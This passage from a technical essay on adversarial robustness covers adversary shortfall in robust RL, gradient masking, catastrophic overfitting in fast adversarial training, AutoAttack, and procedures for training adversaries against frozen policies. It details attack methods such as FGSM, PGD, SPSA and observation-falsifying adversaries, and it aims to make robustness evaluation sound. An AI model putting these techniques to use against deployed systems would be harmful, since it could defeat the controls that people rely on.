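which the authors assume for the policy and, in a modified form, for the adversary. With μ above zero, it rules out flat spots anywhere except at the optimum. The adversary in the earlier two-step example that never discovered the late push sat on exactly such a flat spot.

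The guarantee for DRPG's inner search excludes the same trap in a different way. It depends on D, the largest ratio between the share of time the system spends in a state and the probability that a run starts there. In the two-step example no run starts at full speed, so D is infinite and the guarantee is empty. This suggests starting some of the adversary's training runs in states it seldom reaches. If a few runs began with the robot already at full speed, the adversary would learn the late push there, and waiting would then benefit it in the ordinary runs too. The final measurement must still use the original starting states.

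When D is finite, the same theory gives a test for when to stop training the adversary. The shortfall is at most D/(1 − γ) times the largest improvement that the current gradient predicts for any permitted change. With ten equally likely starting states and γ = 0.9, this multiplier is at most 100. No comparable test exists for a neural network adversary on a walking robot, so developers have to stop when the budget runs out or the training curve levels off.

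### Danskin's theorem and its limits

Step 3 of DRPG treats the adversary as fixed, although a change in the policy also changes the adversary's best response. Danskin's theorem justifies this. Suppose the permitted set is compact, J and its gradient in π are continuous, and exactly one p* gives the highest cost. Then

∇Φ(π) = ∇J(π, p*),

where the gradient on the right is taken with p* held fixed. The adversary's reaction drops out because p* is already at a maximum, where a small shift in p has no first-order effect on the cost.

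An approximate adversary introduces error into the policy's gradient. Near a single smooth peak, an adversary that is off by δ falls short of the worst-case loss by an amount proportional to δ², but it shifts the gradient by an amount proportional to δ. The gradient error therefore scales with the square root of the shortfall, and cutting the shortfall by a factor of 100 cuts the gradient error only by a factor of 10. An adversary that is accurate enough to report a score can still produce gradients too inaccurate to train the policy well.

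If the adversary settles on the wrong peak, the gradient may point in the wrong direction. In the corridor example at a = 0.6, an adversary that blocks the right side finds a cost of 0.4, but the worst case is 0.6. The policy then moves further left, which raises its worst-case cost.

When several adversaries tie for the worst case, a gradient step against one of them can raise the worst-case cost, even if the adversary is exact. Suppose the robot has a second setting, y, for wasted energy, and the worst-case cost is max(a, 1 − a) + 0.5y. At a = ½, blocking either corridor is equally bad. If training uses the left one, the gradient in (a, y) is (1, 0.5), so a step of size η lowers a by η and y by 0.5η. The energy saving lowers the cost by 0.25η, but the robot now uses the right corridor more, and the adversary can block that one instead, which adds η. The worst-case cost therefore rises by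 0.75η.

The general form of Danskin's theorem covers this case. The rate at which Φ changes in any direction is the largest of the rates given by the tied adversaries, so a safe direction has to lower the cost against all of them. Stepping against the shortest weighted average of their gradients does this. In the example, the average of (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5) is (0, 0.5), and a step against it lowers the worst case by 0.25η. Exact ties are rare, but steps are finite, so a step against the worst adversary's gradient alone can also raise the worst case near a tie. In the example, this happens for any a less than 0.375η above ½.

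### What the practical schemes cost

The cheapest scheme gives the adversary one update for each policy update. Lin and colleagues warn that it may oscillate or even diverge in problems like these, and the corridors show how. Let u = a − ½, and let v be the probability that the adversary blocks the left corridor, minus ½. The cost is ½ + 2uv. If both players update at once with step size η, then

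u′ = u − 2ηv and v′ = v + 2ηu,

and the distance from the solution u = v = 0 grows by a factor of √(1 + 4η²) each time. With η = 0.1, it doubles in about 35 updates.

Lin and colleagues stabilize the one-update scheme with running averages of both players. A penalty keeps each player close to its own average, which follows the player slowly. They prove a rate of order 1/ε⁴ for convex rectangular sets. DRPG has a rate of the same order, but it leaves out the work of the inner search, while theirs counts all the work.

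Lin and colleagues also compared the two methods on eight small random problems with five or ten states, giving each method the same total number of policy and adversary updates, either 500 or 1,000. The single-update method converged faster on all eight, and DRPG sometimes oscillated. They suggest that this happened because DRPG holds its policy fixed during the inner search, so the adversary may have changed a lot by the time the policy is updated again. The comparison somewhat favors their method, which they tuned over as many as 225 combinations of settings, compared with 9 for DRPG. Even so, when the total is fixed, extra adversary updates leave fewer for the policy. With ten adversary updates per policy update, only about 90 of 1,000 updates go to the policy.

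Starting each search from the previous adversary reduces the computation needed. Wang and colleagues show that neither J nor Φ can change by more than a constant L times the distance the policy moves, so one policy step of length d raises the old adversary's shortfall by at most 2Ld. When the policy takes small steps, a few updates may be enough to restore the adversary's accuracy. But an adversary stuck at a local optimum that is not the global one will probably stay there, so it is worth starting a fresh one from time to time.

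Another option is to give the adversary a higher learning rate than the policy, so that it stays close to a best response without a separate inner loop. This alone fails for the corridors, where the spiral still expands by a factor of √(1 + 4αβ) with rates α for the policy and β for the adversary. It works if the adversary's objective is curved, for example by subtracting a penalty of (r/2)v². A fast adversary then settles at v = 2u/r, and each policy update multiplies u by 1 − 4α/r, which shrinks it steadily for small α. The penalty also weakens the adversary, so the cost it finds is not a fair measure of the worst case.

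Stackelberg gradients take the adversary's reaction into account directly. The name comes from games in which one player commits first and the other responds. The policy's update direction is

∇_π J − (∇²_πν J)(∇²_νν J)⁻¹∇_ν J,

where ν stands for the adversary's parameters. The second term estimates how the adversary would move if it finished optimizing. For an exact adversary it is zero, as Danskin's theorem implies. For an adversary slightly off a smooth peak, it cancels the first-order error in the gradient. In the penalized corridor game with r = 1, take u = 0.1 and an untrained adversary at v = 0. The ordinary gradient is 0 and the Stackelberg gradient is 0.4, which is correct.

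This accuracy requires second derivatives. For an adversary with 10,000 parameters, the matrix to invert has 100 million entries, so implementations approximate the inverse with repeated gradient-like calculations. Estimates from simulated runs add noise. The formula also fails where the curvature is close to zero, as in the corridor game without the penalty, and it can't move an adversary from a low peak to a higher one.

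An adversarial herd keeps several adversaries and trains the policy against the most damaging one. The justification is that if the cost changes by at most L per unit of change in the adversary's parameters, and every permitted adversary lies within δ of some member of the herd, then the cost under the worst member is within Lδ of the true worst case. For a single wind force between −1 and 1, 20 evenly spaced adversaries achieve δ = 0.05. Using the same spacing for each of ten such forces takes 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, adversaries, so a herd of five or ten neural networks can't cover the set. The herd can still help if one member happens to cause a high cost, and when several members are almost equally damaging, training can combine their gradients. Each additional member needs its own training and test runs. Some versions average over the few most damaging members to make training less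 pessimistic, but the average can only understate the damage done by the worst one.

WocaR, the defense behind the low-walking policy described earlier, estimates the worst case without training an adversary. It applies to false observations. For each state s, it calculates the set A(s) of actions that the policy might take under some permitted false reading, by tracking upper and lower limits through the policy network. It then learns a pessimistic value function:

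Q(s, a) = r + γ × the expected value of [min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state. Suppose the policy would normally take an action worth 10, and a false reading could make it take one worth 4. The calculation uses 4. If the limits are loose and A(s′) wrongly includes an action worth −5, it uses −5, which is too pessimistic. The policy then trains on a mixture of ordinary and pessimistic values. The method needs a second value network and the calculation of the limits, but no simulator runs for an adversary.

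If its values were exact, this Q would be a true lower bound on the return. In practice a network learns it from samples and its estimates may be too high or too low, so it isn't a certificate. Zheng and colleagues' attack did serious damage to policies trained this way.

### When a stronger adversary makes training harder

Li and colleagues found that training can stall against the strongest adversaries, which suggests that fully optimizing the adversary can hinder training.

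Early in training, a full-strength adversary may leave the policy with almost nothing to learn from. For example, it may knock a walking robot over within a few steps, whatever the policy does. Small changes to the policy then barely affect the return, so the gradient is close to zero. A weaker adversary would sometimes let the robot recover, and the policy could learn from the difference in return between recovering and falling.

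This fits the theory better than it seems to, because DRPG's schedule also begins with a loose tolerance and demands accuracy only later. Wang and colleagues say that this allows quick policy updates early on. The stalling problem is a reason to start with a weak adversary, but it doesn't justify reporting the return under one. A developer can also make the task easier by starting with a low limit on the force and raising it gradually, while keeping the adversary accurate at each level. The shortfall then stays small throughout, and the developer knows which disturbances the policy has trained against.

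### Testing the adversary at a checkpoint

A developer can check during training whether the adversary is keeping up:

1. Save a copy of the policy and its current adversary, and freeze the policy.
2. Measure the return of the pair over a batch of test runs.
3. Continue training only the adversary, for much longer than it gets in a normal round. If its learning rate has decayed, raise it again.
4. Measure the return under the improved adversary over a new batch of runs, and call the drop D.

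As with any second adversary, the drop D is a lower bound on the original adversary's shortfall at that checkpoint, up to sampling error.

Suppose the return falls from 900 to 780, with 200 runs in each batch and a standard deviation of 400 between runs. The drop is 120, with a standard error of 400 × √(2/200) = 40. The one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on the shortfall is therefore about 54. The second batch has to be new because the adversary was chosen using the training runs, so reusing them would exaggerate the drop.

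Checkpoint tests add a moderate amount of computation. A training run with 1,000 rounds, each with ten adversary updates and one policy update, uses 11,000 updates. Five tests of 500 adversary updates each would add about 23%, not counting the measurement runs.

If D grows from one checkpoint to the next, the policy is probably improving faster than its adversary, and the adversary needs more updates per round or retraining from scratch. D also helps when choosing among saved policies. If two of them differ by 50 points in found return and D is around 120 for each, their ranking is unreliable until both have been tested against their improved adversaries.

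A drop near zero is much weaker evidence. The adversary that learned only the early push would show D = 0 however long it trained, even though its shortfall is 6. Continued training can reveal that an adversary stopped too early, but detecting a stuck one requires training new adversaries from different starting points.

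## What weak attacks on image classifiers showed

Weak adversaries are easier to study in image classifiers, where the adversary changes one picture instead of disturbing a whole run. An attack takes only a few gradient calculations, so researchers can attack the same network in many ways and compare the damage. They found that several published defenses scored well because they were tested against weak attacks, and that training a network against a weak attack can make that attack even weaker.

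### One-step and multi-step attacks

A classifier with parameters θ takes an image x and gives each possible label a score. The loss ℓ(θ, x, y) is high when the scores favor a label other than the correct one, y. An attack adds a perturbation δ, which may change each pixel value by at most ε. Adversarial training looks for

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [max over δ of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y)].

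The classifier corresponds to the policy, and a single perturbation corresponds to the adversary's whole sequence of disturbances. The bracketed expression is the inner problem. Accuracy under an attack corresponds to the found return.

Adversarial training averages the maximum loss on each image, so each image has its own maximization problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out that training therefore can't keep one adversary and improve it gradually, as RARL does. It has to attack each image from scratch, and the number of steps per attack largely determines how much computation training takes.

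The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓℓ(θ, x, y)).

FGSM uses a linear approximation of the loss and moves each pixel by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. This would solve the inner problem exactly if the gradient were the same everywhere within the limit.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient each time:

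xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓℓ(θ, xₖ, y))).

Π moves any pixel that has gone past the limit back to the limit. PGD-10 takes ten steps, usually from a random starting point within the limit.

Attacks that take more steps reduce a classifier's accuracy further. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network with seven-step PGD (PGD-7) on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color images in ten classes. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale (ε = 8/255), as in all the CIFAR-10 results below unless stated otherwise. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its worst-case accuracy by at least 10 points.

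### Defenses that hid their weaknesses

Uesato and colleagues define the obscurity of a model θ to an attack f as

L(θ) − L̂(θ, f),

where L is the average loss under the best permitted attack and L̂ is the average loss under f. This is the shortfall, written for losses.

They chose four defenses that they expected to have high obscurity, and PGD training, which they did not expect to have it. They attacked each with a method suited to it. The perturbation limit was 2/255 on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs.

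| Defense | Images | Accuracy in the earlier type of test | Accuracy under the stronger attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 10% or less | SPSA |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| Random padding and resizing | ImageNet | 36% | about 1% | Gradients averaged over the random choices |
| Learned denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% | PGD through denoiser and classifier together |
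| PGD training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | just under 47% | PGD and SPSA |

The denoiser had won a competition against more than 100 attacks, none of which had access to it. In the earlier tests of the denoiser and of JPEG compression, researchers computed perturbations on the undefended classifier and then applied them to the defended one. Such perturbations may fail because the two systems differ. Since the denoiser is itself a neural network, ordinary PGD could attack the combined system directly, and it succeeded on every image.

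PixelDefend and JPEG compression needed a different approach. PixelDefend alters each image to make it more probable under a generative model before classifying it. The gradient fades away over this long calculation. JPEG compression rounds its values, so it has no useful gradient at all. Uesato and colleagues attacked both with SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which needs only the value of the loss:

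1. Choose a random direction v by setting each pixel's entry to +1 or −1.
2. Measure the loss at x + hv and at x − hv, where h is a small but finite distance.
3. Estimate the gradient as v · [ℓ(x + hv) − ℓ(x − hv)] / (2h).
4. Average the estimates over many random directions, take a step, and move any pixel that has passed the limit back to it.

SPSA can also succeed where a gradient exists but misleads. Suppose an image has a single pixel, which the attack may change by any t between −1 and 1, and the loss is

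L(t) = t − 0.02 sin(100t).

The loss climbs from about −1 at the left end to about 1 at the right, with small ripples on the way. At t = 0 the slope is −1, so FGSM moves to t = −1 and lowers the loss to −1.01. Moving to t = 1 would have raised the loss to 1.01. With h = 0.5, the ripples almost cancel, so SPSA measures a slope between 0.96 and 1.04 wherever it starts and moves to the right.

Against the PGD-trained network, SPSA did worse than PGD, leaving an accuracy of 51% rather than 47%. Only 0.2% of images fooled the network under SPSA but not under PGD. Uesato and colleagues call this far from conclusive, but it is evidence that the 47% accuracy under PGD didn't depend on misleading gradients.

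### How one-step training weakens its own attack

Gradient masking occurs when a model resists gradient-based attacks because its gradients are misleading, even though damaging perturbations exist. PixelDefend and JPEG compression masked gradients by design, but training can also do so unintentionally.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain why. If training uses a one-step attack, the network can reach a low training loss in two very different ways. It can become robust, so that no permitted perturbation causes a high loss. Or its loss surface can curve so sharply near each image that the one-step attack goes astray:

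ℓ under the one-step attack ≪ max over δ of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y).

The training loss is equally low in both cases, so minimizing it doesn't favor robustness. The curvature needn't be large. In the one-pixel example, ripples with a height of 0.02 reversed FGSM's direction.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a large ImageNet network, Inception v3, that two of them had helped to train for an earlier paper, against a one-step attack with a limit of 16/256. The attack pushes each image toward the label that the network finds least likely. These are the error rates:

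| Attack | Ordinary network | Network trained against the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random half-step, then a half-step along the gradient | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

A random half-step raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. It increased the error more than a first step along the gradient did, so the network's gradients near the image were worse attack directions than random ones.

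Perturbations computed on a different, undefended network caused an error rate of 36.3%, also more than perturbations from the trained network's own gradients caused. Perturbations computed on the trained network were less effective against other networks too, fooling one undefended network on 31.1% of images, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from the ordinary Inception v3. Training had therefore weakened the attack itself, in addition to any resistance it gave the network. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in a way its designers did not intend.

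Their remedy was to add perturbations from other, fixed networks to the training data, since the network being trained can't weaken those. The worst error they found under attacks transferred from unseen networks fell from 40.8% to about 34%. But attacks that used the network's own gradients over several steps, or after a random step, still worked about as well as before. Similarly, a reinforcement learning policy can't weaken a fixed collection of adversaries, but those adversaries don't adapt to the policy.

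### Catastrophic overfitting

Training against FGSM often goes well for a while and then fails suddenly. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this catastrophic overfitting. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several attacks and tested each with 50-step PGD from ten random starts:

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|
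| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The two networks with no robustness have the highest accuracy on unaltered images, so that accuracy can't be used to detect the problem. Wong and colleagues concluded from the 46.06% that a rough solution to the inner problem is enough for training, even though testing needs a strong one. But this result is fragile. Both random-start networks trained against a one-step attack, and increasing the step size from 10/255 to 16/255 removed all robustness.

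Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed one collapse in detail. Around the 23rd epoch, or pass through the training images, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone watching only the training attack would have seen the network's robustness double. They also measured gradient alignment,

the average of cos(∇ₓℓ(x), ∇ₓℓ(x + η)),

where η is a random perturbation within the limit. It equals 1 when the loss is a straight line within the limit, which is when FGSM is exact. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Before that, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so FGSM had been a nearly perfect adversary until the network changed.

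Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse even in a network with only one layer of four filters, using a limit of 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

They also tested why a random start helps. It makes the perturbations smaller on average, about 7/255 per pixel instead of 8/255, and a straight line fits the loss better over shorter distances. It may also make them more varied, as Wong and colleagues had suggested. With early stopping in both cases, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start. At a limit of 10/255, training with random starts collapsed too. Their own method, GradAlign, penalizes low gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse at every limit they tried, but training took about three times as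 long as with FGSM.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the network every 25 batches and found that the whole collapse took about 75 batches. Moving the weights in a straight line from their running average to their collapsed values changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness, so the training loss did almost nothing to pull the weights back.

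A slightly stronger attack can also miss the collapse. During Pan's collapse, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the network. A tester who switched from the one-step attack to the three-step one would have wrongly concluded that the network was becoming more robust.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens it to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger pattern. *SORA* (2026) sorts the many proposed fixes by strategy, such as adding noise or adapting the step size during training.

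Some of the fixes work well. Pan checks accuracy under PGD-10 after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average if that accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best. On CIFAR-10, four such runs averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks described below, compared with 50.49% for PGD training, and took about half as long. Without the reset, half the runs collapsed. A weak training attack was therefore good enough as long as a stronger attack was used to monitor robustness. The checkpoint test for disturbance adversaries serves the same purpose but takes much more computation. Even PGD-10 missed one failure, in which a run kept a high score on the monitoring images while losing its robustness on the test images.

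### A convergence test and what it misses

A developer can also ask whether an attack has finished its search. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measure this with a first-order stationary condition. For an image x⁰ and a perturbed version xᵏ with gradient g = ∇ₓℓ(θ, xᵏ, y), it is

c(xᵏ) = max over permitted x of ⟨x − xᵏ, g⟩ = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨xᵏ − x⁰, g⟩.

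The angle brackets mean that two lists of numbers are multiplied entry by entry and the results summed, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. So c is the largest further increase in loss that the current gradient predicts. It is zero if the gradient is zero, or if every pixel has moved by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, perturbed images with a lower c fooled the network more often. They also used c during training, stopping each attack once c fell below a threshold that shrank linearly to zero over the run. Like the tolerance in DRPG, this threshold allows weak attacks early and requires accurate ones later. In a simpler trial, using FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs and PGD afterward gave a more robust network than using PGD throughout.

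When the loss is concave in the image, with a single hill and no ripples, c is an upper limit on the damage the attack missed. A neural network's loss isn't concave, so c can be zero at a very poor solution. In the one-pixel example, PGD with tiny steps starts at 0 and stops at t = −0.0105, on top of the nearest ripple. The slope there is zero, so c = 0, even though the loss is only 0.007 and 1.01 is possible. At FGSM's endpoint, t = −1, c is also 0, because the slope is negative and the pixel can't move any further in the negative direction. The loss there is almost the lowest in the range.

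A masked gradient can produce the same false result. Pan describes flat regions where the network is so confident in its label that the gradient almost vanishes and attacks with few steps stall. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) adds that an idealized, continuous form of PGD can't distinguish a local maximum from a saddle point, where the loss still rises in some directions.

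Random restarts are the usual way to strengthen a weak attack. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that most attacks benefit from them, especially on networks trained to be robust. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The resulting perturbations were far apart, but their losses were similar, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues took this as evidence that PGD is good at finding perturbations that maximize the loss, though they acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could exist.

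Agreement between restarts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the losses can be tightly concentrated and all far too low. Suppose the loss is the sum of the rippled curve over all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. With tiny steps, each value climbs only to the top of its nearest ripple. Good and bad starting values average out across the image, so nearly every restart ends at about 3% of the highest possible loss. By my estimate, the best of 100,000 restarts would reach about 7%.

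Some small real networks don't behave like this. Wong and colleagues used an exact solver on small networks that classify handwritten digits, with a perturbation limit of 0.1 on a 0–1 scale. One network had an accuracy of 97.66% under PGD and 96.7% according to the solver, and another had 97.53% and 96.8%, so PGD overestimated accuracy by a percentage point or less. The solver couldn't handle the same networks at a limit of 0.3, or any network trained on larger images.

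### How testing changed

After many defenses had failed, researchers began to expect defenses to be tested against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defense. In one of Uesato and colleagues' examples, a detector that used a generative model to flag improbable images caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD attacks with 1% false alarms. When they changed the attack's objective to find images that were both misclassified and probable, the detector caught none of them.

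Designing an attack for every defense takes skill, and testers can do it badly. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, provides a fixed minimum. It combines four attacks:

- PGD with automatic step sizes
- a version of the same attack that aims at chosen wrong labels
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label
- Square, a random search that uses no gradients

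An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, Croce and Hein tested most of the recent defenses and found that those reported to beat PGD training without extra data were less robust than claimed.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than 20 training methods on the same network, ResNet-18, without extra data. Their CIFAR-10 results show that even 50 steps of PGD can pick the wrong network:

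| Training method | Accuracy under PGD-50 | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSAT (one-step) | 51.46% | 38.33% | 13.1 points |
| PGD | 46.31% | 44.33% | 2.0 points |
| LIET (one-step) | 55.97% | 49.99% | 6.0 points |
| PGD with averaged weights | 54.17% | 50.49% | 3.7 points |

SSAT leads plain PGD training by 5 points under PGD-50 but trails it by 6 under AutoAttack. If AutoAttack found the true worst case, the earlier selection bound would allow a loss of up to 11 points. LIET's lead over PGD with averaged weights also disappears under AutoAttack, where the two differ by only half a point.

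Accuracies near 50% are typical of a small network trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images, and the record is higher. Pan and Yao note that the leaders on RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, use various larger networks and sometimes hundreds of millions of synthetic images. They warn that so much synthetic data can blur the distinction between training and test images and make the scores too high.

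### Where the parallel with reinforcement learning weakens

The two fields are most alike in selection, because training in both can favor a model that makes the adversary fail without being robust. SSAT's lead under PGD-50 is misleading in the same way as ATLA's lead under SA-RL.

Gradient masking carries over to some disturbance adversaries but not to others. An adversary that falsifies observations may run FGSM or PGD on the policy network to find the most harmful observation, and a policy can mask its gradients just as a classifier can. An adversary that learns to push a robot usually learns from sampled returns without differentiating the policy, so misleading gradients in the policy network can't affect it directly, although it can still converge to a local optimum.

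Such an adversary faces three difficulties that PGD avoids. The first is that it has to explore. It learns only from the states that its own disturbances produce, which is why one adversary in the two-step example never found the late push. PGD doesn't have to explore, because it gets a gradient for every pixel at once, including pixels it hasn't changed.

The adversary also usually can't differentiate through the simulator or the physical robot, so it has to estimate gradients from trials, much as SPSA does. Uesato and colleagues describe gradient-free methods as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based ones, and say that current adversarial training wouldn't be practical if the classifier weren't differentiable. A disturbance adversary may need a whole run to get one noisy return, whereas SPSA gets a precise loss from one pass through a network.

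Finally, the adversary has to plan, because a push changes which states later pushes can reach, and its damage may appear only hundreds of steps afterward. The loss for an image, by contrast, reflects the whole perturbation at once. Planning is a bigger obstacle than the number of choices, since three force components over 1,000 steps make 3,000 numbers, about as many as a CIFAR-10 image contains.

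All three difficulties tend to leave a trained disturbance adversary further from its best response than PGD is from its own. So the success of PGD training on images is weak evidence that training a policy against a learned adversary makes it equally robust.

AutoAttack's scoring rule also has to change for reinforcement learning. It uses the worst result from four attacks on each image, which is fair because an attacker sees the image first and could try all four. If runs involve chance, taking the lowest return of four adversaries on each run would give too low a figure, because no real adversary knows in advance how the randomness will turn out. The tester has to average each adversary's returns and then take the lowest average.

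## How to train new adversaries against a frozen policy

AutoAttack can test any image classifier without preparation, because its four attacks start afresh on each image. A disturbance adversary has to learn how a particular policy reacts, so a tester has to train new ones for every policy. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the policy, together with everything else that affects its actions.
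2. Combine the frozen policy and the simulator into a single environment that takes a disturbance as input and returns the next state.
3. Set the adversary's reward at each step to the negative of the policy's reward.
4. Train the adversary in this environment with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
5. Freeze the adversary too, and average the policy's return over new episodes.

That average is the found return.

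### What to freeze

Freezing a policy requires fixing its input normalization as well as its weights. Many robot policies rescale each sensor reading by a running mean and standard deviation, and the software may keep updating both during a test. Suppose a speed has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, so that the network receives 2 when the robot moves at 1 m/s. If the disturbed runs widen the standard deviation to 1 m/s, the network receives 1 at the same speed and may act differently. The adversary is then attacking a different policy from the one intended for use. The disturbance limit can also shift if it is set in rescaled units, because an error of 0.1 is 0.05 m/s before the change and 0.1 m/s after it. Andam and colleagues' attack library, advrl, saves the normalization statistics alongside each policy's weights.

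Many algorithms train a policy that picks actions at random around a preferred one, and developers often switch off this exploration noise after training. Removing the noise changes the policy and its worst case, so the tester should attack the version that will run in practice.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy that receives the adversary's "temperature", a number that controls how randomly the adversary acts. A tester has to fix this input at the value it will have when the policy is deployed.

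### What to reward and what to measure

The new adversary's reward should be the negative of the policy's reward, without terms that developers add to help the policy learn, such as Wu and colleagues' risk term.

The adversary's objective should also cover the same period as the measured return. With a discount factor of 0.99, damage 300 steps ahead counts 5% as much as immediate damage. An adversary trained this way may miss a slow attack that would lower the undiscounted return over 500 steps. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the mismatch but makes training noisier.

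Step 5 uses an ordinary mean. Andam and colleagues keep the sampling error small by scoring each attack over 1,000 episodes, but they report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the returns. An adversary that makes a robot fall in one run out of five could leave the interquartile mean almost unchanged while cutting the expected return by up to 20%.

### Why the merger works

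Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper relies on a lemma that describes the merged environment exactly for observation attacks. Let s be the true state, ŝ the false reading and a the policy's action. The probability that the next state is s′ is

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a).

The policy reacts to the false reading, the simulator reacts to the true state, and the sum runs over every action the policy might take. The adversary's reward is the policy's average reward for that transition with the sign reversed:

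r̂(s, ŝ, s′) = −Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a) r(s, a, s′) / p̂(s′ | s, ŝ).

Both formulas depend only on the current state, the adversary's choice and the next state. The adversary's problem is therefore an MDP whose actions are the false readings, and an optimal solution of that MDP is a best response to π.

Suppose a robot stands near a ledge, and an adversary chooses whether the robot's policy receives the true reading, "near", or a false one, "clear". The policy brakes with probability 0.9 on "near" and 0.2 on "clear", and without braking the robot falls half the time. The true reading therefore leads to a fall with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the false one with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The adversary only has to learn that the false reading leads to a fall eight times as often as the true one, which requires no information about braking.

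In the lemma, a large penalty on any reading outside the disturbance set keeps the adversary within it. In practice, Zhang and colleagues' adversary outputs a change to the reading, and the software clips the result to the permitted range.

They also applied the lemma to an agent in a small grid world. Without an adversary, the agent easily reached its goal. When the adversary could shift the agent's perceived position by one cell, the agent repeatedly ran into a trap. The agent used no neural network, so the weakness was in the strategy itself.

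### Policies with memory

The lemma as stated doesn't cover recurrent policies. For these, the state of the merged process is the pair (s, h), where h is the policy's memory of earlier readings.

A tester with access to the network can give h to the adversary directly. Otherwise the adversary can infer h from the history of the run, because the initial memory and the sequence of readings usually determine it. Zhang and colleagues used recurrent adversaries against recurrent policies for this reason. If the adversary adds random noise to its outputs, its history should include the false readings it actually sent, because those readings changed h.

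Memory can also exist outside the network, for example in a filter that smooths the motor commands or a delay between command and movement. If the rules limit the total force over a run, the adversary needs the remaining amount as an input. In runs of fixed length, its input should also include the step number, since a slow attack is useless near the end.

### How much access to use

A tester may have access to the policy's weights, only to its outputs for chosen readings, or only to its behavior during runs. More access makes the search for an adversary easier without making the result less valid, because V(π) is a minimum over all permitted adversaries, however the tester found them. The rules of the test should separately specify what the adversary may observe during a run.

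SA-RL needs only the policy's behavior, because it runs the policy as a black box. A tester with access to the policy's outputs can also try many false readings without running the simulator, or estimate gradients as SPSA does. A tester with the weights can compute exact gradients, which PA-AD and an older attack called Robust Sarsa both use. Robust Sarsa learns to predict the return after each action, then looks for a false reading that steers the policy toward an action with a low predicted return. The policy's gradients are less helpful for training adversaries that push the robot, because the damage also depends on the simulator.

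### SA-RL or PA-AD

For the Ant robot, an SA-RL adversary has to choose 111 changes per step, one for each sensor reading. A PA-AD adversary chooses only eight numbers, one for each motor, which make up its target action, â. The gradient calculation that follows tries to

minimize ‖π(ŝ) − â‖² over the permitted readings ŝ.

This second stage is usually a single FGSM step, which can fail when the policy's gradients are masked, even if the adversary has chosen a damaging target. Andam and colleagues' library can use PGD instead.

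PA-AD did much better than SA-RL on Ant and in Pong, but neither method is reliably stronger on robots with fewer sensors. Andam and colleagues tested six training methods on three robots with 11 or 17 sensor readings. SA-RL produced the lower return in 12 of the 18 cases, even though they trained fewer adversaries with it (600 per policy, against 1,296 with PA-AD). The largest differences were on Walker2d, and they went both ways. A policy trained with the researchers' own method, Advis, earned 2,155 under SA-RL and 3,620 under PA-AD, while a PA-ATLA policy earned 4,701 under SA-RL and 3,737 under PA-AD. A tester who has the weights should run both attacks, as is now common. For example, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) lists results under SA-RL, PA-AD and several simpler attacks, followed by the worst score.

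### Where to start

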